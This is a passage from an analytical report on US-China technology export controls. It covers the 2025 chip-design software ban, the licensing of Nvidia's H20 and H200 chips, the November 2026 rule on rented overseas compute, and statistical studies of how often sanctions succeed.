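Synopsys (2025) announced that its letter from BIS came on 29 May, and there is good reason to believe it. On 28 May its managers told investors that they had received nothing. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) reports that on 29 May a source at a Chinese chip design company said Synopsys's software could still be downloaded, but Cadence's software and Siemens's Calibre could not. Some accounts give 23 May for Synopsys as well, probably because Siemens told reporters that the government had informed the whole industry that day. It is unclear why BIS wrote to Synopsys six days after the others.

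| Company | Date of letter | What it stopped in China | After the withdrawal on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 23 May | Downloads of its software | Began restoring access |
| Siemens | 23 May | Access to software and technology in the two categories | Had resumed sales and support by 3 July |
| Synopsys | 29 May | New orders, sales and services | Expected to restore access within three business days |

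The ban therefore lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys.

BIS can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Kirkland notes that these letters had traditionally named particular customers, whereas the EDA letters treated the whole of China as a risk. The EDA letters bound only the companies that received them, and BIS could issue and cancel them quickly.

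### Software for magnets

The software ban was one of several American countermeasures. In late May and June the United States also began requiring licences for exports of ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics. It suspended licences for GE Aerospace to supply engines for the C919, China's new airliner, and for American companies to sell equipment to Chinese nuclear power plants.

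Reuters' *US Lifts Block on Chip Software, Ethane for China Rare Earths* (2025) quotes a source familiar with discussions inside the US government, who said that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate". It wanted China to back down on rare earths, after which the two countries would return to where they had been in February or March.

In Kranz's bargaining model, a country concedes half the difference between the two sides' losses, so it could concede less by adding restrictions that increase the other side's losses. Suppose the United States would lose 30 from the magnet shortage and China would lose 10 from existing American measures. The United States then concedes (30 − 10) / 2 = 10. If it adds restrictions that make China lose another 20, the losses are equal, so it concedes nothing and each side withdraws its newest measures.

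The order of events also suggests that Washington used the ban to hold China to its promise. The London talks ended on 10 June, but the United States kept the ban in place while Chinese magnet shipments recovered during the month. On 27 June, China's commerce ministry confirmed that it would review export applications and that the United States would cancel its restrictions. The United States sent letters withdrawing the software ban on 2 July and ended the ethane requirement the same day. Liu's *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks* cites a report that Washington then told GE to restart its engine shipments.

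The software was only one item in the exchange, so it can't fully explain China's concession on magnets. Ethane and engines may have mattered as much. But the ethane ban also cost Americans money, because China bought just under half of US ethane exports in 2024.

### Security control or bargaining chip?

There was a real security case for restricting the software. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, told reporters that EDA tools were among the last foreign technologies still available to Huawei, which used them to design its next processors (Tom's Hardware, *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*). The United States had already restricted software for the most advanced type of transistor in August 2022, and extending that control would have been a natural next step.

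But the way BIS carried out the ban doesn't look like such a step. BIS normally consults industry at length before imposing a control of this kind. This time it gave the companies so little guidance that they stopped almost everything they did in China. The ban made no distinction between Huawei and a company designing chips for washing machines. It came while Washington was accusing China of holding back the magnets promised in Geneva. When BIS withdrew the letters, it did not replace the ban with anything narrower.

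The timing and the Reuters source's account of the plan suggest that the ban was a negotiating tactic. The withdrawal alone is weak evidence of this, because a government under enough pressure might also trade away a control that it had introduced for security reasons. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) also concluded that the ban looked like a negotiating tactic, because keeping it would have been so disruptive.

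BIS kept enforcing its targeted controls after the ban ended. On 28 July, less than four weeks later, BIS (2025) fined Cadence $95 million for earlier illegal exports to organisations on the Entity List. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied the National University of Defense Technology and other developers of supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. BIS thus punished sales to a military university while allowing sales to the rest of China, roughly as it had before May.

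An observer could use the same signs to judge whether a control in a later dispute is meant to last. A control that officials mean to keep usually has technical thresholds, named users and a published rule, and they don't usually impose it days after the other side's latest restriction. None of these signs is conclusive, because officials often disagree, and some who supported the software ban may have hoped it would stay.

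### What the ban cost the software companies

According to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025), China provided 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and about 12 percent of Cadence's. Synopsys shares fell by more than 10 percent in two days. The company's revenue was $1.74 billion for the quarter from May to July, so a 34-day halt put roughly $100 million of sales in China at risk, though existing contracts probably protected much of that.

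The more visible damage came later, when Synopsys reported in September that revenue from its design IP business had fallen from $463 million to $428 million in a year. This business sells ready-made blocks, such as memory connections, that customers build into their own chips, so customers who put off a new chip also put off buying the blocks for it. On the earnings call, chief executive Sassine Ghazi said the export restrictions had disrupted "design starts in China".

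SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025) reports that Synopsys cut its full-year profit forecast by about 16 percent and that its shares fell more than 18 percent in after-hours trading. The ban was only partly responsible. Ghazi also named trouble at a large chip manufacturer and poor decisions by Synopsys itself, and the company had just borrowed heavily to buy the engineering software firm Ansys. Revenue from its design automation segment, which includes the EDA tools, rose 23 percent in the same quarter, partly because of Ansys.

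### What Chinese rivals gained

Shares in Chinese EDA companies jumped when news of the ban broke, but their sales have been less impressive. 浦 and 陈 (2026) report in *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速 数字全流程与AI产品布局日益完善* that revenue at Empyrean Technology, China's leading EDA supplier, grew 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. But in the first half of the year, its software sales grew only 4.9 percent, while its technical services sales grew 54 percent. Excluding one-off items, the company made a loss over the nine months.

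If the ban had frightened Chinese designers into switching from Western software at once, Empyrean's software sales should have grown much faster. A surge in sales during the ban would have raised the figure that later sales are compared with, but this can't explain much of the slow growth, because the ban covered less than six weeks of the half-year used for comparison. Designers may still be switching gradually, since a team rarely changes tools in the middle of designing a chip and many customers have already paid for Western licences.

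Empyrean is also much smaller than its American rivals. Its revenue for those nine months was about 960 million yuan (roughly $140 million). Synopsys took in twelve times as much in a single quarter of 2025.

### Chinese tools in 2025 and 2026

Huawei and several Chinese software companies had developed design tools for chips of 14 nanometres and larger by March 2023, according to Caixin. These tools were well behind the 3-nanometre processes of the leading factories, but those factories were largely closed to Huawei anyway. The larger problem in 2025 was that Chinese companies' tools were good for some stages of design but weak for others. Tom's Hardware judged the Western products far more versatile.

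Chinese companies worked to fill gaps in domestic chip design software in 2026. Li's *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (2026) reports that Empyrean agreed to buy control of Easy-Logic, which makes software for optimising logic circuits, for about $33 million. Empyrean also invested in a company that specialises in placement and routing. It said AI agents had cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026).

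At a forum in Beijing in November 2026, Huawei presented a working chain of Chinese chip design (EDA) tools that it had tested on an actual chip project. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) describes two of the tools, both from the Hangzhou company Phlexing. One calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, which determine how fast signals travel, and the other checks whether the chip's power supply is reliable. Phlexing's chairman called the project the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain.

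This is progress, but it is hard to tell how much because the report doesn't give the size of the chip's transistors, how long the design took or how the result compares with a chip designed using Synopsys or Cadence tools. A toolchain that can produce one chip with Huawei's engineers on hand may not suit a small company with an ordinary budget.

Chinese design tools may catch up sooner in three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits on top of each other. Huawei hopes that stacking will let it match advanced chips without the lithography machines it can't buy. Empyrean has released a physical verification tool for these designs, and researchers at Peking University have built a prototype design tool. Analysts cited in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) still expect it to be very hard for Chinese companies to break American dominance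 of the market.

The American companies are improving too. Synopsys and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to build a model, GPT-Synopsys, that would automate much of chip design. Coding agents could help China replace Western EDA software in less than the five to ten years that Natalucci and Rebucci expected. But AI could also widen the gap between Chinese and Western software if the best design tools come to depend on the best models and on decades of data from earlier designs. There is little evidence yet on which effect will be larger.

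### The threat of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, the day after China announced its wider rare earth package, President Trump threatened new export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November, alongside an additional 100 percent tariff. He did not define critical software, which might have meant only EDA tools, or also the operating systems, databases and engineering programs that Chinese companies use every day.

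The controls never took effect because the two governments reached the Busan truce first. The threat may have helped persuade Beijing to suspend its package, but it came with the tariff, so nobody can separate their effects.

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have cut off China's access to design software again. In October, Synopsys was still seeking business in China and hoped to work with Chinese AI laboratories on design tools for the local market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule affects some Chinese chip designers, but by making it harder for them to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

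### Did a short ban waste the chokepoint?

Critics can argue that the ban gave Beijing a reason to pay for alternatives, as the model by Clayton and colleagues predicts, while doing little lasting harm to Chinese companies. A new chip takes about a year or more to design, and the ban lasted only 40 days. But it showed all of these companies, including those with no military business, that they could lose their tools overnight.

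Tom's Hardware adds that China won a symbolic victory, because Washington had made an export control negotiable in trade talks. Four months later the two governments bargained over the Affiliates Rule. The software ban may have made that bargaining easier, although Washington would probably have faced the same demand without it.

One reply is that the ban helped restore the supply of magnets when American car plants needed them. The United States gave up only a restriction that hadn't existed in early May, and it could reimpose it. A chokepoint that a government never uses also has little bargaining value, especially if it will fade anyway.

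The lesson wasn't new to China either. Huawei had been working on replacements for years, and Schnitger Corp recalled at the time of the ban that large Chinese electronics companies had built their own tools in case of restrictions like these. Empyrean's slow software sales in early 2026 suggest that the ban added less to this effort than the critics fear, but they aren't conclusive, because Huawei's spending on its own tools wouldn't show up in Empyrean's accounts.

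Partial substitution also helps less with design software than with minerals. A buyer who finds another source for a third of its gallium is already much better off, but a chip designer with Chinese tools for four of the five stages still can't finish a chip without help from abroad. American leverage may therefore stay strong while Chinese companies fill the gaps one by one, then drop quickly once they have a complete set of tools that ordinary designers trust. This makes Huawei's November project more worrying for Washington than Empyrean's market share would suggest.

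The ban was probably justified in 2025, because American manufacturers badly needed magnets and Washington gave up little. A second ban would be harder to justify. The United States withdrew the first within six weeks, so Beijing may decide to wait out another, and Chinese designers will have better substitutes for Western software. Whether they renew their Western licences over the next few years will show how many of them took the warning seriously.

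## What happened to the controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has formally repealed only one of its major controls on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned countries other than China. It has weakened others without repealing them, by granting licences it used to refuse or by suspending enforcement. In November 2026 it added a new control during a truce with China.

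| Control | Began | Raised in talks with China? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits on AI chips | October 2022, widened October 2023 | No known deal on the limits themselves | In force |
| Chipmaking equipment, including EUV | October 2022, widened 2023 and 2024; Dutch block on EUV since 2019 | No announced concession | In force |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | December 2024 | Beijing reportedly asked for relief in August 2025 | In force |
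| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | No sign of it | Unenforced since May 2025; mostly removed November 2026 |
| Licence requirement for the H20 chip | April 2025 | Yes, according to two cabinet members | In force, but licences available since July 2025 |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Yes | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Near-total refusal of H200 licences | October 2023 limits | Trump told Xi of the change; no public Chinese demand | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
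| Rented compute abroad | November 2026 | Beijing protested | In force; existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence |

### Chips, machines and memory

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links and kept selling. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the data-link test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

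TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some weaker chips that pack their performance into a small area. Those limits still stand, but the US government has changed how it responds to licence applications.

The controls on chipmaking machines have only become tighter. The Dutch government has withheld permission for ASML to sell EUV machines to China since 2019, and no announced deal between Washington and Beijing has changed that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the equipment controls have kept SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from getting past 7-nanometre production. It estimates that, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output, the total computing power of Huawei's AI chips would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027.

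The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which BIS restricted from sale to China in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The research group Epoch AI considers the HBM shortage the main obstacle to higher Chinese chip output, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the HBM restrictions eased as part of a trade deal. They didn't get this, although every H200 that Washington now licenses contains 141 gigabytes of HBM.

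### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before President Biden left office. It would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world and controlled the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of some advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

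That was one day after the Geneva truce, but it was almost certainly not a concession to China. Morrison Foerster describes months of protest from industry and allied governments, which had far more to lose from the rule than China did. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law, and Beijing complained that the warning undermined the Geneva deal.

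BIS did not remove most of the Diffusion Rule from its regulations until November 2026. It deleted the control on model weights but kept the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. By then, companies had been unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits. The chip is slow at training models but has enough memory to run them well. Chinese buyers received more than a million in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). The same source relays a report that the White House dropped a plan to restrict the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dined with Trump. BIS imposed a licence requirement anyway in April 2025, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

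Huang met Trump again on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", and Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in Geneva and London, though officials had said a month earlier that it was not up for negotiation. Lutnick also told CNBC that the H20 was Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

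The administration thus gave two different reasons in the same week. The magnet explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because Chinese magnet shipments had already risen sevenfold in June, after the London deal. Washington might have been fulfilling an earlier private promise, or trying to keep the magnets coming. But in August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell their restricted chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing had no reason to want that term, which suggests that Trump also saw the sales as good business.

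### The Affiliates Rule and Nexperia

Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often buy American technology through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The Affiliates Rule closed that route by adding up the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chipmaker and another owns 25 percent, their combined stake is 55 percent, so the chipmaker needs the same licences as its owners.

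One company affected was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. Dutch court papers show that in June 2025 American officials told the Netherlands that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. On 30 September, the day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch government invoked a Cold War law that let it block Nexperia's management decisions. The government said it was worried about mismanagement and denied acting under American pressure.

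China replied on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 percent of the company's chips. A Nexperia chip may cost a few cents, but carmakers had few approved substitutes. By the end of the month Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other manufacturers were warning of stoppages. After the Busan summit the White House announced that China would let the shipments resume, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. The dispute between Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations continued, and in February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of the company.

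The dispute shows that China's leverage goes beyond minerals. Chip packaging is low-margin work that companies moved to China to save money, and market concentration data would not have identified a single plant in Dongguan as a chokepoint. The dispute also made the Affiliates Rule more burdensome for Washington, because the rule could involve any ally whose companies have Chinese owners on US export-control lists.

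The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same year that China suspended its October rare earth package, so the two governments almost certainly bargained over the rule. It is the clearest case in the table of the United States suspending a control in exchange for Chinese restraint.

### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025, five weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* had argued against such sales. It calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything Chinese companies could make.

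The January 2026 rule that put this into practice applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which excludes Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips. According to the Federal Register text, exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

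BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than at a site of its own in Malaysia, even though it could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia from another company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that Congress was moving to restrict such rentals in the same month that BIS eased its restrictions on the H200, and called these mixed signals.

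### Beijing's campaign against American chips

Beijing was reluctant to accept the H20 and H200 even after Washington allowed their sale. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Officials then urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and by November the government had reportedly barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.

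The H200 met similar resistance. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let it in, though some shipments later got through. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November. The American conditions may also have kept that number down.

Beijing's policy makes sense if it wants to protect the Chinese market for Huawei. Before the export controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and no domestic rival could have grown much while Nvidia held that share. Officials may also have been bargaining. They had little to lose by turning down the H20 if they might get a better chip later, and a better chip did become available.

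Chinese AI developers had another reason not to fight for the H200, which is that they could rent newer chips abroad.

### What the November 2026 rule does

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The rule that followed took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

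Its core provision requires a licence for any advanced AI chip that the seller knows will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. By comparison, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 older chips. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough computing power to run a modest service or train a small model, but no company could build a leading model with that amount.

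Several provisions make the limit hard to dodge:

- **Linked sites.** Because linked data centres count together, an operator can't split a large Chinese customer between ten buildings.
- **Change of use.** A data centre that bought chips for European customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese ones more than the limit, even if it bought them second-hand.
- **Foreign equipment.** The rule sets no minimum share of American content, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server changes nothing.
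- **Existing customers.** Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can. The government's reason for the requirement is a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

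The last major change affects Chinese chip designers, who need foreign factories to make their best chips. Since January 2025, a factory such as TSMC has had to presume that any advanced processor it makes is a restricted AI chip. BIS introduced that presumption in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, after TSMC had unknowingly made chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. A factory could overcome the presumption if the designer was on an approved list, or if the factory or a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule narrows these options for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A Chinese firm designing an advanced chip for cars may now struggle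 to get it made abroad, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI training.

The controls still have gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

### How much compute is at stake

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the rule that China's AI developers had computing power equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips and would have 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Chips rented abroad accounted for 1 million of the 4.6 million and would account for 2.8 million, or nearly a third, of the 8.8 million. To stay under the new limit, operators would have to spread those 2.8 million chips over about 3,700 unconnected data centres.

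According to The Straits Times, the think tank expected smuggling to supply another 7 percent, which works out at about 600,000 H100s. Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute then. Both estimates can be right only if smuggling almost stopped after 2025 or if the think tank counts it more narrowly. Grunewald thinks rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of the current total.

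Trade statistics suggest that smuggling continued. Nanos and colleagues found that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they go first, so the gap consists of servers that went through other countries. Many are ordinary servers that need no licence, but those that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach.

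Chinese companies would have about 6 million H100s' worth of compute at the end of 2027, instead of 8.8 million, if Washington enforced the rule perfectly and they found no replacement. That would still be more than they have today. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects the effects of two American policies further into the future. In one, Washington keeps licensing H200s and lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers. In the other, it stops H200 sales and enforces the limits on rentals and smuggling. The table shows the projected ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies under each policy.

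| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supervised rentals | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China into making its own chips faster. If they are right, the realistic choice for 2030 is between strict enforcement with strong Chinese production and open sales with weak Chinese production, and the American lead is fivefold in both. Strict enforcement would then widen the lead only for a few years. If Chinese production instead depends mainly on machines and memory that China can't get, strict enforcement more than triples the lead in 2030. The evidence from SMIC and the HBM shortage favours this view for now, and Beijing has been pushing for self-sufficiency whether or not Washington allows chip sales.

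### Beijing protests and then extends its own pause

China's commerce ministry said the rule violated what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures. On 23 November the United States also added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms to the Entity List. Megaspeed had rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and is under investigation for smuggling, which it denies. The next day Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, although it could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension run out.

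Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. He said China's response would depend on how much the measures harmed Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao, the Fudan University scholar, thinks Beijing is keeping the AI dispute separate so that it doesn't spread to the rest of the relationship. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm, with a party leadership congress in 2027.

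Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing may have announced the extension several days early to send Trump a message. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in the month over ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and had just returned. Wilder says Trump's support for Huang was very reassuring to the Chinese, but accepts that China had probably planned the extension before Huang came back. Zhao rejects the idea that the extension was a reward.

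Zhou's explanation is the most useful because events can test it. Existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences. The gallium suspension and the rest of the truce will both have expired by then unless the governments renew them, so Beijing will have to decide on both extensions before it knows how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Some of the damage has already begun. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

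### Why Washington made concessions

Farrell and Newman blame Chinese leverage. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, they treated that June's framework deal with Beijing as the moment when the United States learned what it was like to have its own methods used against it. Their account fits the Affiliates Rule well. It also helps explain why some controls never appeared, since the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had been told to avoid tough new measures against China during the trade talks. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Presidents rarely admit to such caution, so the remark deserves some weight.

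Mineral leverage explains the H200 decision poorly. The Busan truce was already in place when Trump announced the decision. Beijing had not publicly demanded the chip, and it then obstructed imports. A government under pressure would normally offer something the other side wanted. Company lobbying and the president's own preferences explain the decision better. Huang had argued for sales to China throughout the year and had unusually good access to Trump, who attached a payment to the Treasury both times. The H200 was also the only case in which Washington relaxed a long-standing limit rather than a control it had introduced in the previous few months.

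Some officials may have believed that older chips were safe to sell. That would explain why Blackwell chips stayed off the market, but not why the same administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, though the chip hadn't changed. A chip's age is a poor measure of danger if the H200 beats every chip China can make. Whether such sales are safe also depends on how soon AI systems can build their own successors. Rhodium notes that people who expect this soon want to deny China compute now, while Huang's camp considers that development one more step in ordinary progress.

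Ratner and Danby, in an essay partly reproduced in QOSHE's *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (2026), agree that China's minerals forced Washington to back down and later loosen its technology controls. But they think the deeper cause was that the United States had never prepared threats of its own. China relies on the dollar, and on America and its partners for energy, capital, technology and export markets, but successive administrations had avoided exploiting this. They think Beijing, meanwhile, had spent years working out where it could hurt Washington most.

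They overstate the case a little, because the United States found leverage in May 2025 when it cut off design software, ethane and aircraft engines. But it improvised those measures in a few weeks and dropped them almost as fast, which supports their complaint about preparation. If they are right, American concessions in 2025 had less to do with the balance of dependence than with which government had prepared. A better-prepared Washington would then concede less in the next dispute, even if it still lacked rare earths.

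The November 2026 rule is the best available test of these explanations, because American politics had changed a great deal while American dependence on Chinese minerals had hardly changed in the preceding year. New gallium and magnet plants were still mostly unfinished. Within two weeks, Trump's party lost the midterm elections, Huang resigned and Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly on Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

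Chinese leverage did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls when the domestic political balance shifted, even on the day Trump left to meet Xi. Domestic politics probably had more influence on when the rule came out than on whether it did. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that a version was already near completion, and the mapping of Chinese rentals had begun months earlier.

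Beijing's leverage over minerals seems to have won it delay and the suspension of one new rule. It has not changed the limits on chipmaking machines or memory, and Trump allowed H200 sales for other reasons. This is less than Farrell and Newman's account suggests, though the effect could look larger by spring if the administration quietly grants licences to data centres with Chinese customers. Rhodium considers a muddled middle course the most likely outcome, partly because officials still fear Chinese retaliation.

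### Bills that would tie the president's hands

Many members of Congress want to stop the president from trading chip controls away. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write the power to control rented compute into law. Other bills would require the government to track AI chips after export, or press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act, the most direct of these bills, would let Congress review licences for advanced chips before the chips go to China, as it reviews large arms sales.

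The arms sales precedent is not encouraging. Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never overridden such a veto. A bill that banned sales of chips above a fixed performance level would bind the president much more tightly. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its supporters will have to start again with Democrats in control.

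A statutory ban would make chip controls last longer but make them less useful in negotiations. Beijing would have no reason to offer magnets for something the president couldn't deliver, so American negotiators would have to offer concessions on tariffs, aircraft engines or design software instead. For members of Congress who see the controls as a matter of security, taking chips out of the negotiations is the purpose of the law. The ban would also prevent the president from easing the controls in an emergency, such as another shortage that closes car plants, unless Congress included a waiver. Presidents usually insist on one, and a president who wanted a deal would probably use it.

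## Statistical studies of coercion and of substitution after a cutoff

Researchers have compiled datasets of hundreds or thousands of cases to measure how often economic pressure works, because a handful of famous disputes can't show this. Most cover sanctions, which are restrictions one government places on trade, finance or travel to change another's behaviour. Studies of substitution are fewer and usually follow one material or one group of companies.

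### How often sanctions win concessions

The oldest large dataset of sanctions, which Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott first published in 1985, now covers 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer counts about a third of them as successes. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) explain the scoring in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*. Coders give each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and call 9 or more a success. An episode in which the sender got part of what it wanted, partly because of sanctions, therefore scores 3 × 3 = 9 and barely counts as a success. The political scientist Robert Pape applied a stricter standard to an earlier version of the data and found that only 5 percent of sanctions succeeded.

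The TIES dataset (Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions) also covers threats that governments never carried out. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) records 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. The target gave in at least partly in 27 percent of all cases, or 37.5 percent of those with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements count as successes, these figures rise to 41 and 56 percent. Success rates can therefore range from 5 to 56 percent, depending on the definitions used.

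How well two countries got along before the dispute matters more consistently. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases between countries on cordial terms, 33 percent between neutral ones and 18 percent between antagonists. Most of the successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. This fits Drezner's theory that rivals concede less because they expect future conflict.

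Demena and van Bergeijk combined 334 estimates from 37 studies to test whether such patterns are consistent across the literature. They found that sanctions work better when the two countries had good relations, traded a lot beforehand and settled the dispute quickly. The United States and China meet only the trade condition, which is also the least certain of the three because the raw estimates for it vary enormously and average slightly below zero. Even in the leading journals, results conflict on all three conditions.

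### How threats distort the record

A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they are imposed. Datasets of imposed sanctions therefore miss many cases in which the threat alone succeeded. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets and 60 concede at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, and 10 of those later concede. The government has won 70 concessions from 100 threats, but a dataset of imposed sanctions would record only 10 successes in 40 cases.

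Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested this with 195 disputes in which the United States threatened other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American law requires officials to announce such threats formally, so researchers can find the disputes that ended early.

| Subject of dispute | Cases | Success when the US only threatened | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
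|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
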